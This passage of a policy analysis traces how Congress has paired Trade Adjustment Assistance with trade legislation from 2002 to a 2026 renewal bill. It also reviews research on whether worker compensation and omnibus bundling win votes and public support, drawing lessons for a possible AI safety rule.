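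The evidence for 2002 is better. The president's negotiating power had lapsed in the 1990s, and President George W. Bush wanted it back. On December 6, 2001, the House voted 215 to 214 for a bill that renewed the power without worker aid. ProPublica's *House Vote 481* lists 194 Republicans and 21 Democrats in favour. TAA had expired two months earlier, and Democrats said they would not grant the power unless Congress renewed the aid. Committees in both chambers drafted aid bills. Leaders tentatively agreed to vote on the two subjects separately, but they eventually combined them in one bill.

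The Trade Act of 2002 renewed TAA for five years and expanded it. The act merged NAFTA-TAA into the program, extended eligibility to workers at suppliers and other related firms, and created a tax credit for health insurance. It also introduced a wage supplement for workers aged 50 or over who took lower-paid jobs. The House passed the combined bill by 215 to 212, and the Senate passed it by nearly two to one, with Democrats divided.

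The trade power thus won 215 votes in the House without the aid and 215 with it. The combined bill contained other changes, so the comparison isn't clean, but the aid produced no visible gain in House votes. Any Democrats it attracted seem to have replaced Republicans who disliked it. In the Senate, Democrats held a narrow majority, controlled which bills reached the floor, and treated the aid as a condition for passing the trade power. Bush could probably have won the House vote on TPA without the aid, but he would have had trouble getting a bill through the Senate.

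### Separate aid, then four bills in 2011

When the aid next came up for renewal, in 2007, the parties had changed their minds about tying it to trade, as each wanted to concede as little as possible to get what it sought. House Democrats passed a bill to extend TAA to service workers and raise its benefits. Republicans and the Bush administration objected to the cost and wanted any renewal to come with new TPA and approval of pending agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea. Democrats wanted the aid considered separately.

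The Senate never took up the House bill. The programme's authorization expired at the end of 2007, and Congress kept it going through yearly spending bills. The recession then allowed Democrats to get what they had wanted without making a trade concession. The economic stimulus act of February 2009, which passed almost entirely on Democratic votes, opened TAA to service and public-sector workers and increased funding across the programme. These changes lapsed in February 2011, and the older, narrower rules returned.

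By then Republicans controlled the House, and President Obama wanted Congress to approve the three agreements. His administration and Democratic leaders treated renewing TAA as a condition for approval. The order of the votes mattered because TPA rules required Congress to vote on an agreement once the president submitted it, but nothing required a vote on aid. If the agreements went first, House Republicans could drop the aid or senators could filibuster it, and its supporters could no longer hold up the agreements in response.

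The Senate Finance Committee first tried putting the aid inside the South Korean bill. But TPA rules limited such bills to provisions "necessary or appropriate" to implement the agreement, and opponents doubted that the aid qualified. Many members also wanted to vote on each measure separately. So leaders arranged four bills in a fixed sequence:

1. On September 7, 2011, the House passed a routine renewal of trade preferences for developing countries. The Senate needed a House bill to amend, because the Constitution requires revenue measures to begin in the House.
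2. On September 22 the Senate added the aid to that bill and passed it by 70 to 27.
3. Obama sent the three agreements to Congress.
4. On October 12 the House approved the agreements and then the aid, which passed by 307 to 122. The Senate approved the agreements the same evening.

This arrangement addressed the risk that those who gain from a reform will accept it without compensating those who lose. Supporters of the aid had secured a Senate vote and assurances from House Republicans before the trade agreements advanced. The compromise kept service workers eligible and restored much of the 2009 funding, but it dropped public-sector workers, reduced wage insurance and expired at the end of 2013.

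In 2011 the Republican House would very likely have approved the three agreements with no aid at all. But the agreements had waited years for a vote, and the president decided when to submit them, so the aid did more to get them submitted than to win votes.

### June 2015

The 2011 law provided for a reduced programme after its main provisions expired at the end of 2013. This version excluded many service workers and ended the health credit. Congress then postponed the complete phase-out due in January 2015. Obama meanwhile needed TPA to finish the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, and he asked Congress to renew both TPA and the programme.

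The Senate put fast-track trade authority and worker aid in one bill and passed it on May 22, 2015, by 62 to 37. VoterVoice's *H.R. 1314* shows 48 Republicans and 14 Democrats in favour. Republicans alone were well short of 60 votes, so the bill depended on Democrats, who could have insisted on the aid.

In the House, Speaker John Boehner and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader, worked out a procedure that split the Senate's bill (Arkansas Online, *Obama derailed on trade bill*, 2015). Members would vote on TAA first, and both parts had to pass. Leaders could pass the aid with most Democrats and some Republicans, then pass TPA with most Republicans and a few Democrats, so hardly anyone would have to vote for something they opposed. The House adopted the rule by only 217 to 212 (House Rules Committee Democrats, *Senate amendment to H.R. 1314*, 2015).

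The plan needed Democrats who opposed TPA to vote for the aid anyway. Some objected that the Senate version relied on a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and left out public employees. Leaders tried to fix the first problem on June 11 by removing the cut through a separate trade bill, which passed by 397 to 32. Hospital and doctors' groups then said that if the Senate agreed, they would no longer regard a vote for the aid as a vote to cut Medicare.

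The main objection to the aid was tactical, because voting it down could help stop fast track. In the House debate on June 12, Representative Brad Sherman of California said: "If you are against fast track, vote 'no' on TAA" (Congressional Record, 2015). David Price, a North Carolina Democrat who also opposed fast track, called this tactic "devious and reckless" and said he would not put displaced workers at risk for it. Obama had come to the Capitol that morning to ask Democrats to vote for the things they believed in. A Republican manager read out a White House warning that anyone voting against the aid was "signing the death certificate for this assistance". Unions pressed Democrats to vote against the aid, although the programme served their members.

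Pelosi announced her position minutes before the vote. Roll Call's *Pelosi Announces Opposition to Trade Legislation* (2015) reported that she described herself as a strong supporter of TAA but said that "its defeat — sad to say — is the only way" to slow fast track. The House rejected the aid by a wide margin and then passed TPA by 219 to 211, but the bill stalled.

According to the Congressional Record (2015), only 13 of the 157 Democrats who voted against TPA voted for the aid, compared with 27 of the 28 who voted for TPA. More than 100 Republicans voted for TPA but against the aid, which would have passed easily with their votes. They disliked the programme enough to let their own trade bill stall. Boehner, who had voted for the aid, changed his vote to no before the count closed because House rules allow only a member on the winning side to ask for a second vote. He promptly asked for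 one.

Leaders gave themselves more time by putting an extension for the second vote into the rule for an intelligence bill, but they never held it. They separated the two measures instead:

| Date, 2015 | Chamber | Measure | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Senate | TPA and aid together | 62–37 |
| June 12 | House | Aid, as one half of the Senate bill | 126–302 |
| June 12 | House | TPA, as the other half | 219–211 |
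| June 18 | House | TPA alone | 218–208 |
| June 24 | Senate | TPA alone | 60–38 |
| June 25 | House | Aid, in a trade preferences bill | 286–138 |

On June 18 the House attached TPA to a bill about the retirement savings of federal police officers and firefighters. The Hagstrom Report's *House repasses TPA* (2015) counted 28 Democrats in favour, the same number as the week before. Leaders planned to add the aid to a popular bill renewing trade preferences for African countries. By the time the aid returned to the House, TPA had cleared Congress, so defeating the aid could no longer stop TPA. LegiStorm's *House Floor Ticker Archive* (2015) shows the aid passing by 286 to 138. Pelosi voted for it this time. She said that she wished the aid were better and that she did not want to vote against the African preferences.

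These votes are the closest thing in the record to an experiment. With the aid taken out of the package, TPA received one fewer vote in the House, and the number of Democrats supporting it did not change. The 28 pro-trade Democrats apparently supported TPA on its merits or because the president asked them to. But the test is imperfect, because members voting on June 18 knew that leaders had promised to bring the aid back within days.

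That promise probably mattered more in the Senate. The vote to end debate on TPA alone was 60 to 37, and 60 was the minimum needed, so any one of the Democrats in favour could have stopped the bill. They agreed to vote for TPA before the aid, the reverse of the 2011 order, which meant trusting Republican leaders. The leaders kept their word, and had a practical reason to, since they expected to need some of the same Democrats when the Pacific agreement itself came up.

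The House Democrats who voted down the aid failed to stop TPA and delayed it by less than two weeks. They also kept the programme, although the White House had warned that they would lose it. Members who suspected that it would come back had little reason to fear voting it down. When everyone expects Congress to pass a side payment later anyway, neither side gains much leverage by threatening its loss.

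### Expiry in 2021 and 2022

The 2015 law renewed the aid for six years and again set out what would happen afterwards. On July 1, 2021, the programme shrank to a version officials called Reversion 2021. Service workers, about 30 per cent of the workers certified in 2020, could no longer file new petitions. Workers whose jobs had gone abroad could qualify only if the destination country had a trade agreement or certain other trade arrangements with the United States. The cap on training money fell from $450 million to $220 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2021). On July 1, 2022, the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups, though workers already in the programme kept their benefits.

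TAA's money was mandatory, but the end date in the statute closed the programme anyway.

TPA lapsed at almost the same time, since it covered only agreements reached before July 1, 2021. President Trump had used it once, for the agreement that replaced NAFTA. President Biden never used it and let it expire, according to *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* (LeClercq, 2026). With no president asking Congress for trade powers, supporters of the aid could not demand its renewal in exchange for their votes on those powers.

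House Democrats then tried to renew TAA through other bills. In November 2021 they put a renewal through 2028, with wider eligibility, into the Build Back Better Act, a bill on social spending and climate. In February 2022 they put similar language into the America COMPETES Act, a bill on competition with China that included subsidies for chip factories. The House passed both bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), but neither renewal became law. Congress cut Build Back Better down to the Inflation Reduction Act, which had no TAA provisions.

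The House and Senate could not agree on a full version of the competition bill, so in late July 2022 Congress passed the parts with the widest support as the CHIPS and Science Act. The act funded chip factories and research but did not renew TAA, which had closed to new workers about four weeks earlier. The vote was 64 to 33 in the Senate, with 17 Republicans in favour, and 243 to 187 in the House.

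The chip bill passed without the aid, which was easy to drop. The bill gave money to an industry and did not threaten factory workers with new imports, so no group of injured workers opposed it. Its Republican supporters had no reason to accept a programme that most of their party had long disliked. The aid's champions also wanted the chip subsidies, and blocking the bill would have meant losing them without bringing the aid any closer.

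This is the closest match in the trade record to a bill on AI or chips. Leaders dropped the worker programme when they cut the bill down to what could pass.

### The renewal bill of 2026

On March 4, 2026, Representative Linda Sánchez of California, the senior Democrat on the House trade subcommittee, introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would renew the programme for seven years and repeal the clause that closed it. It would also loosen the 1974 test by deleting the word "importantly", so that imports would only have to contribute to a layoff. It would cover workers whose employers lost export sales, cover public employees again, bring back the communities programme, and make the health credit permanent.

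The AFL-CIO and the car workers', steelworkers' and machinists' unions endorsed Linda Sánchez's bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance. *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026), from her office, describes a large backlog of petitions that the Labor Department cannot act on. But the bill contains no trade powers that Republicans might want. In September 2026 it was still in the Ways and Means Committee with 29 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB7805* (2026). Congress has rarely renewed the aid in a bill of its own, and the clearest example, in 2007, extended it for three months.

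Officials are dismantling what remains. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that will remove its regulations on aid to firms in September 2028, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reported. Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti* noted that a government funding law extended the African trade preferences through 2028, so the programme whose renewal carried the aid in 2015 will not need renewing soon.

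Sánchez's bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. The new Democratic majorities can then bring another version to a vote, though they will still need some Republican votes in the Senate. LeClercq reports that Democrats are discussing how to take tariff powers back from the president, and she urges them to restore Congress's role in setting the goals of trade negotiations. Congress could combine worker aid with a new TPA bill, as it did in 1974, 2002 and 2015. But both Trump and Biden have made trade policy largely without Congress, under old tariff statutes, and a president who does not need TPA has no reason to accept worker aid in exchange for it.

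## What studies of Congress show about compensation and omnibus bills

Adding or removing worker aid barely changed the count in the House votes of 2001–02 and 2015, but those votes alone are weak evidence for a general rule. Economists and political scientists have therefore studied many votes and members to learn who votes for the aid, whether the prospect of aid makes members more willing to accept a trade deal, and what happens to measures when leaders attach them to larger bills.

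### Which members vote for the aid

*Compensating the Losers* (Rickard 2015) examines which senators who support freer trade also vote to fund aid for workers displaced by it. Rickard found only five seriously contested Senate votes between 1980 and 2004 that concerned only TAA funding, because Congress usually puts the money in large spending bills. She matched these with votes on trade policy from the same or an adjacent Congress, which gave her four pairs.

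About 70 per cent of the legislators who voted against freer trade voted for more aid, while those who voted for freer trade split evenly. Among pro-trade senators, those with more constituents working in exporting industries were more likely to support the aid. A rise of one standard deviation in exporting employment (roughly the typical gap between a state and the average) added five percentage points to the likelihood of support. Workers in exporting industries seldom lose their jobs to imports, so Rickard infers that their senators backed the aid to limit opposition to trade. Pro-trade senators from states with more import-competing workers, whom the programme is meant to help, were less likely to vote for it.

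So some of the winners will pay to protect a policy they like. Rickard's method can't show whether the payment changes anyone else's vote, because she left out every vote on a bundle. She quotes Senator Don Nickles, an Oklahoma Republican, who said in 2004 that more generous aid had been "added to the fast-track promotion bill to encourage people to vote for it". His remark is good evidence that the sponsors meant the aid to win votes, but it doesn't show that the aid did so.

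The 70 per cent figure should worry anyone planning a bundle. Most of the members keenest on worker aid opposed the policy it was supposed to help, and when the votes were separate they could vote for the aid and against the policy. An AI rule would also have no obvious equivalent of the exporters. If it prevents accidents, the benefit is spread over the whole country, so few senators would have a block of constituents with a direct interest in using aid to win over its critics.

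### Whether expected aid wins votes

The most direct test is Lake and Millimet's *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2015), which analyses 4,647 votes by House members on the eleven trade agreements that came to a recorded vote between 2003 and 2011.

For each district, they built an index of how much aid a worker who lost a job to trade could expect. They took the share of TAA petitions that had recently succeeded in each industry, weighted it by the district's mix of industries, and multiplied that by the share of the average wage that the state's unemployment benefits replaced. If 60 per cent of petitions from a district's industries succeeded and benefits replaced 40 per cent of wages, the index would be 0.24. If the success rate rose to 70 per cent, the index would be 0.28, and on their main estimate the member's chance of voting for a trade agreement would rise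 by about 1.6 percentage points.

Across the whole sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected aid raised the chance that a representative voted for a trade agreement by 1.8 percentage points, or about eight votes if every district got the increase. The agreement with Central America passed in 2005 by a vote or two, and a small cut in expected aid would have defeated it. The agreement with Oman passed by 218 to 212 and would have needed a cut about six times as large to fail. Lake and Millimet calculate that the other nine would have passed even if workers had expected no aid.

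The effect varied widely among members. It was 2.7 points in districts where the agreement threatened many jobs and 1.2 points where it threatened few. It was 5.8 points for newly elected members and zero for those who had served about 15 years. This fits the idea that aid protects members who fear the voters. But only 237 of the 670 members in the sample ever voted both ways, so most took the same side every time, regardless of how much aid their constituents could expect.

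The estimate is also fragile. It is statistically significant only by a lenient test, and it shrinks and loses that significance when Lake and Millimet measure petition success over five or ten years instead of three. An earlier draft, Lake and Millimet (2014), put the effect at more than three points for a typical member, or nearly 14 votes. In that draft, only Democrats reacted to the threat of lost tariff protection, but in the later version only Republicans did. The published article, Lake and Millimet (2016), keeps the 1.8-point estimate and calls the effect modest.

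A sponsor could not use even a firm estimate to decide whether to add a worker title to a bill. TAA existed throughout the period, and the study compares districts that could expect more from it with districts that could expect less. The model also gives each agreement its own baseline in each region, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all of a region's members in the same way, including a promise from party leaders to renew the programme. The result therefore does not reflect the 2011 renewal, which leaders moved alongside three of the eleven agreements.

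Aid may not affect votes on AI bills in the same way either. It seems to have mattered most to members of Congress whose constituents would be hurt by the trade deal, but an AI safety rule would not hurt the workers who received the aid.

### Projects for individual members

Leaders can also win votes by giving members something for their districts. Evans (2004), in *Greasing the Wheels*, studied this use of pork-barrel projects, mainly in the federal highway bills of the late 1980s and early 1990s. House committee leaders handed out road projects, and members who received them were more likely to vote with the leaders. Evans concludes that the practice works, and that many leaders accept its drawbacks to pass broader legislation.

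Her results probably overstate what a worker fund could do. A committee chair can withhold a road project from a member who votes no, but can't withhold worker aid from that member's constituents. A research centre or training institute in a named district would be a closer AI equivalent of the road project.

Evans also covers the bargaining over NAFTA in 1993. Rickard cites the economists Katherine Baicker and Marit Rehavi for the view that the promise of worker aid secured the agreement's passage. Lake and Millimet describe a study of the vote by Robert Baldwin and Christopher Magee (2000), which estimated that NAFTA would have failed without campaign contributions from business groups. Both claims could be true, because several influences can each be decisive in a vote that close.

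### Why close bills distort the comparison

Comparing bills that carried aid with bills that didn't can make aid look less effective than it is, because leaders add aid when they are short of votes. Suppose Congress considers 100 bills, half of them easy and half close. The easy ones pass nine times in ten with or without aid. The close ones pass four times in ten without it and six times in ten with it. Leaders add aid to 40 of the close bills and, for other reasons, to 10 of the easy ones. On average, 33 of the 50 bills with aid would pass, compared with 40 of the 50 without it, even though aid improved the close bills' chances.

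| | With aid: bills | With aid: passed | Without aid: bills | Without aid: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close bills | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Easy bills | 10 | 9 (90%) | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| All bills | 50 | 33 (66%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |

In this example, aid never hurts a bill, and eight close bills pass because of it. Yet bills with aid pass 14 percentage points less often than bills without it. Researchers could see the true effect if they separated the close bills from the easy ones, but they would need to know how close each bill was before leaders added the aid. The recorded vote gives only the margin afterwards.

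The same thing happens with individual members. If committee leaders give projects to undecided members, the recipients may vote yes less often than their colleagues even though the projects are winning votes. If leaders reward their allies instead, the projects will seem to win more votes than they do.

Data on floor votes also leave out bills that never reach the floor. Leaders prefer not to hold votes they expect to lose, so most bills that get a vote pass, as did all eleven agreements that Lake and Millimet studied. If aid made a hopeless bill winnable, the bill would appear in such data only as one more that passed.

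To avoid this problem, a study needs aid that varies for reasons unrelated to the vote count. Lake and Millimet come closest, because they use an industry's record with the Labor Department and a state's unemployment benefits, which don't depend on how many more votes the Speaker needs. As a check, they also predicted benefits from the health of each state's unemployment fund and its legal maximum payment. The estimate then fell by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant, although they found no sign that the original estimate was biased.

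For whole bundles, a researcher would need something similar across bills, such as a budget rule that happened to strip the aid from some bills but not others, or leaders' private counts of how members meant to vote, taken just before and after the aid was added. None of these studies has either, so the paired House votes remain the closest thing to such a design.

### Riding on a must-pass bill

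Omnibus bills distort the comparison in the other direction. Krutz identified 1,180 major bills between 1949 and 1994 and classed 242 as omnibus. Each of these covered at least three broad policy fields or ten narrower ones, and was much longer than the average major bill. Congress enacted more than 98 per cent of the omnibus bills. A worker fund inside one would almost certainly have become law, whether or not it had won the bill any votes.

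Krutz therefore asked instead how bills come to be attached to omnibus bills. He used a statistical model to compare the 511 bills that leaders attached with the rest of the 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered from 1979 to 1994. He estimated that opposition in Congress multiplied a bill's odds of attachment by about four, and opposition from the president by about eight. For a bill with the average 16 per cent chance of attachment, opposition in Congress would raise that chance to about 43 per cent, and opposition from the president would raise it to about 61 per cent.

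Bills that would have had to pass through many committees were also more likely to be attached to other bills. In 1982 a programme of airport grants was stuck, partly because five House committees and four Senate committees claimed jurisdiction over it. Senate leaders attached it to a popular tax bill. Norman Mineta, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, said that otherwise there would have been "contentious amendments".

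Prominent bills were less likely to be attached. For a bill that otherwise had an even chance, a rise of one standard deviation in press coverage cut the probability of attachment by 44 percentage points. Krutz argues that members resent losing their say over something important. If leaders had tried to slip President Clinton's health plan into a budget bill, he writes, "members would go ballistic". He judged opposition and other features by reading the write-ups in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, so his results partly depend on what its reporters noticed. The results also can't show that the attached bills would have failed alone.

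On this evidence, a worker fund is a better candidate for a must-pass bill than a frontier AI rule, which would attract far more attention. Congress has already helped a group of workers this way. The 2017 spending package included the Health Benefits for Miners Act, which continued health coverage for retired coal miners. *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson 2023), a study of the non-spending bills that Congress adds to omnibus spending packages, uses the act as an example.

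Reynolds and Hanson used interviews and comparisons of legislative text to study who decides what goes into omnibus bills. They found that the process was informal but not centralised, contrary to the usual picture of party leaders writing a huge bill behind closed doors. Ordinary members could get their proposals considered, the committees responsible for a subject could still keep things out, and the additions had support from both parties. Reynolds and Hanson also cite Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson (2020), who traced "hitchhiker" bills that became law inside other bills and found them to be common.

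This differs considerably from Krutz's account, in which leaders use omnibus bills to pass contested measures despite opposition. The two studies cover different decades, and Krutz looked at omnibus bills of every kind, including budget bills that the majority could pass without the minority's help. If the newer study is right, sponsors of a worker fund would need the agreement of senior members of both parties on the committees that handle labour and tax, and could not count on a friendly leader to insert it overnight.

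Leaders also have tools smaller than an omnibus bill, such as the manager's amendment, a set of late changes put forward by the member in charge of a bill. The doctoral dissertation *Legislating Under Restrictive Rules* (McKissick 2024) finds that House leaders can use these amendments to win members' votes for rules that limit debate, but that they do so inconsistently.

### New opponents and new committees

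Adding worker aid to a bill can also lose votes. In June 2015, as House Republican leaders sought a majority for the merged trade bill, Muhlhausen argued in the conservative Daily Signal that passing it would be a mistake (*Trade Adjustment Assistance Does More Harm Than Good*, 2015). He described fast track as vital to trade agreements but objected to the worker aid. Two weeks earlier, in *Program in Trade Bill Likely Hurts, Not Helps, Workers and Promotes Cronyism* (2015), he had called the pairing a textbook example of logrolling. Rickard argued at the start of 2015 that aid helps trade deals succeed, but her post for the London School of Economics at the end of the year was headlined *This year Trade Adjustment Assistance has been a stumbling block rather than a stepping stone* (2015).

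The omnibus trade bill of 1988 did not need its worker provision to pass, and the provision nearly stopped it. President Reagan vetoed the first version, mainly because it required employers to give workers 60 days' notice before closing a plant, and the Senate failed to override the veto. Congress then passed the notice requirement as a separate bill, which Reagan let become law without his signature, and sent him the trade bill without it. By Krutz's count, the trade bill had involved 14 House committees and nine Senate committees. The final version passed by 376 to 45 in the House and 85 to 11 in the Senate.

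Each extra committee a bill must clear also lowers its chance of passing. Suppose a bill has an 80 per cent chance of clearing its one committee and a 60 per cent chance on the floor, or 48 per cent overall. If adding a worker title sends it to a second committee with the same 80 per cent chance, its chance on the floor has to rise to 75 per cent to keep the overall figure at 48. Lake and Millimet's estimate suggests that worker aid is unlikely to add that much unless the vote is very close. The calculation assumes that each committee decides independently and that leaders don't bypass committees. Leaders often do bypass them when assembling an omnibus bill, which is one reason that bills spread across many committees end up in omnibus bills.

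But a sponsor who accepts one addition to an omnibus bill has to resist others. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* describes the pressure on party leaders, from inside and outside Congress, to allow "just one more item". Each item gives some members another reason to vote for the bill but may lead others to vote against it.

### What survives after enactment

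Studies of how long laws last mostly examine individual programmes and rules, so they offer only indirect evidence on bundles. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) analyses which domestic federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003 ended, and when. It finds that programmes end more often than people assume, and that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affect their chances of survival. A programme is more likely to end when the coalition that enacted it has lost seats.

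That suggests a worker fund enacted mainly by Democrats would be at risk when Republicans regained control. But TAA's end doesn't fit this pattern well. The program closed while Democrats held both chambers, because the law had an end date and opponents only had to block a renewal. A permanent fund would be harder to end, but sponsors might have to give up permanence to get it enacted.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik uses case histories to argue that a reform lasts when it breaks up the interests that benefited from the old policy and leads companies and other groups to invest in the new one. Good intentions and a large majority when the bill passes are not enough. He chose his cases for what they could teach, so they can't show how often reforms last.

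In 1996 Congress replaced crop subsidies that rose when prices fell with fixed payments that were due to decline over seven years. The payments made it easier for farmers to accept the change, but their lobby remained intact. When prices fell, Congress began giving farmers emergency money in 1998, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies linked to prices. Farmers had kept the compensation and regained much of the support it was meant to replace.

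Airline deregulation, enacted in 1978, has lasted by contrast. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and the airlines reorganised their networks around competition, so nobody had much reason to bring the old system back. The same act promised monthly payments to airline workers who lost their jobs because of deregulation, but Congress never funded the payments.

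## How voters and industries respond to compensation

Legislators who add worker aid to a contested bill often hope that voters will notice the aid and object less to the rest. Researchers have tested this with surveys, election results and records of industries' requests to the government. Most of the evidence comes from trade and climate policy. The experiments on AI are newer and mainly test whether fear of losing jobs makes people want regulation, aid or both.

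### What support for a bundle means

Suppose a pollster asks 100 voters about an AI rule, a fund for displaced workers, and a bill containing both.

| Voters | Support the rule alone | Support the fund alone | Support the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who like both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15 who like only the rule | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| 30 who like only the fund | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 15 who like neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
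| Total | 55 | 70 | 64 |

The rule has 55 percent support on its own and 64 percent when bundled with the compensation fund, so adding the fund helps a sponsor who needs a popular bill. But none of these voters has changed their mind about the rule itself. If a later Congress let the fund lapse, support for the rule would fall back to 55 percent.

Compensation might also make people like the restriction itself more. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of participants that a worker fund already exists, then asking everyone about the rule alone. Most climate experiments compare support for a bundle with support for a rule, so they can't separate this effect from the appeal of the compensation, though some trade research comes closer.

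### Whether aid softens opposition to trade

Embedded liberalism is political scientists' term for the bargain many rich countries made after the Second World War, when governments opened their economies to trade and insured their citizens against some of the losses. The bargain rests on the assumption that such insurance reduces opposition to trade. Hays, Ehrlich and Peinhardt (2005), in *Government Spending and Public Support for Trade in the OECD*, found support for that assumption in data on individuals. Amri and colleagues (2014), in *Trade and Welfare Compensation*, used surveys from 1995 and 2003 in ten OECD countries to argue that higher welfare spending increases public support for trade.

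Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Governments may find it easier both to open their markets and to fund generous welfare states where citizens already trust them, in which case the spending would not be the cause of support for trade. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they randomly choose who hears about the aid. Ehrlich and Hearn ran one in 2014, described in *Does Compensating the Losers Increase Support for Trade?*, and later researchers cite it as evidence that compensation affects people's attitudes. But participants hear about the aid moments before giving their opinion, and many voters may never hear of the programme at all.

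Margalit (2011) matched TAA applications made between 1996 and 2004, which covered about 2.1 million workers, with layoffs and presidential votes in more than 3,000 American counties. Voters punished the president's party substantially more for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially to offshoring, than for jobs lost to other causes. Between 2000 and 2004, this difference was smaller in places where the Labor Department had approved more of the affected workers for aid.

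The effect on the national result was small. Margalit estimated that trade-related job losses reduced the incumbent's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2004, according to Good Authority, a political science website, and aid could offset only part of that loss. The government did not approve applications at random, so places with many approvals may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions or state officials who were better at helping workers apply. Voters were also judging a president after the layoffs, not deciding whether to support a trade bill.

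Aid also seems to affect what industries ask for. American companies and unions can request antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, compared these requests across counties that had suffered similar trade shocks. Companies and unions made fewer requests in counties with a history of successful TAA petitions. The same was true within the steel industry, which uses antidumping duties heavily. Successful TAA petitions also helped Democratic candidates.

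The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours free trade, found these results surprising and argued that TAA had failed to win support for trade. The results and Cato's argument could both be right, because aid may lead a steel town to ask for fewer tariffs without persuading its union to accept the next trade agreement, as the unions' stand in June 2015 showed.

Kim and Pelc found that aid and protection act as substitutes, so people who get one ask for less of the other. For workers who fear AI, a limit on the technology is like a tariff. If aid reduces their demand for limits, a worker fund could weaken support for the AI restrictions it was meant to help pass, particularly if Congress enacted the fund first. The effect would matter less for a rule that covers only dangerous capabilities, since such a rule gives workers little protection from displacement.

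### Climate policy with jobs attached

Climate policy resembles AI regulation more closely than trade policy does, because both restrict an industry to prevent future harm. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, asked Americans about hypothetical climate proposals with and without social and economic measures. Adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points, according to the Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of the paper.

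A later experiment, *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), found no such gains. It surveyed 2,521 American adults in 2021, half liberal and half conservative. One group rated four climate policies on their own: a carbon tax with rebates, research funding, tax incentives for clean energy, and a clean electricity requirement. Four other groups rated the same policies with something added. Respondents used a four-step scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

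| Added to the climate policies | Change in average support | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | No group |
| Roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | No group |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | Conservatives fell by about 0.09 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | Liberals fell by about 0.12 |

Each of these estimates has a standard error of 0.02, so the experiment could have missed a small gain. The largest loss is equivalent to about one person in four moving down a step, such as from slight support to slight opposition. The pause on regulations was meant to attract conservatives, but their support barely changed, while liberals liked the package less. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may weigh the part of a bundle they dislike more heavily than the part they like.

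The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Marshall and colleagues drew the redistribution measure at random from four policies: a tax rise on households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, and support for unionised clean energy jobs. None offered retraining to workers the climate policy would displace. People may see retraining as repairing the damage the policy does, and a cash programme for everybody as a separate political cause. They might also see aid for workers displaced by AI as a separate cause, since AI safety rules don't displace those workers.

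The two studies also differ on whose support changed. In the 2020 experiments, support rose among Democrats and did not change among Republicans. Both studies suggest that a sponsor who needs Republican senators is unlikely to win over their voters with worker aid.

The form of compensation also matters. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022) found that people in coal regions preferred spending that benefited the whole community to money for the affected workers alone. Older research on unpopular local projects found that people tend to see public goods as appropriate compensation and cash as closer to a bribe.

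Payments also can't change minds if people don't notice them. Switzerland returns carbon tax revenue to residents, and Canada did so until April 2025. In surveys that Matto Mildenberger and colleagues reported in 2022, many people in both countries did not know about the money or underestimated how much they got. Telling people the true amount raised support modestly in Switzerland but may have widened the gap between the parties in Canada.

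### The Spanish coal agreement

People in Spanish mining towns did notice their compensation. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) studies an agreement that Spain's Socialist government reached with mining unions, companies and provincial governments on October 24, 2018, after six weeks of talks. The agreement called for closing 28 coal mines in Asturias, León and Teruel by the end of 2019 and spending €250 million on the affected areas from 2019 to 2027.

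About 1,677 miners and subcontractors were due to lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners got €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and access to retraining. The rest of the money went to new businesses, economic development and restoring land around the mines. The total was about €149,000 per lost job, although much of it did not go to the workers. Union and business negotiators said the protections for workers and the investment in local industry were both crucial to winning their support.

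The agreement became law in January 2019, and a week later the prime minister called an election for April 28. Bolet and colleagues compared 108 municipalities affected by the closures with 416 others in the same three provinces. The Socialist vote rose in both groups between 2016 and 2019, but by about 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. It had moved in parallel in the two groups over the four elections from 2008 to 2016, which makes it less likely that the mining areas were already shifting towards the Socialists. The estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for population, education and unemployment.

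In a municipality of the sample's average size, about 4,200 people, 1.8 points would be at most 76 votes. The direction of the result is striking because Margalit and others have found that voters usually punish a government when local jobs disappear.

The result measures support for the party, not for mine closures. Voters may have rewarded the Socialists for the money, for consulting the unions, or for being the party most likely to carry out the deal, without coming to like the closures. European Union rules already required Spain to shut uncompetitive mines by the end of 2018 if they had received state aid, and the industry depended on subsidies. Many residents probably compared the agreement with closure on worse terms, whereas opponents of an AI rule can hope for no rule at all.

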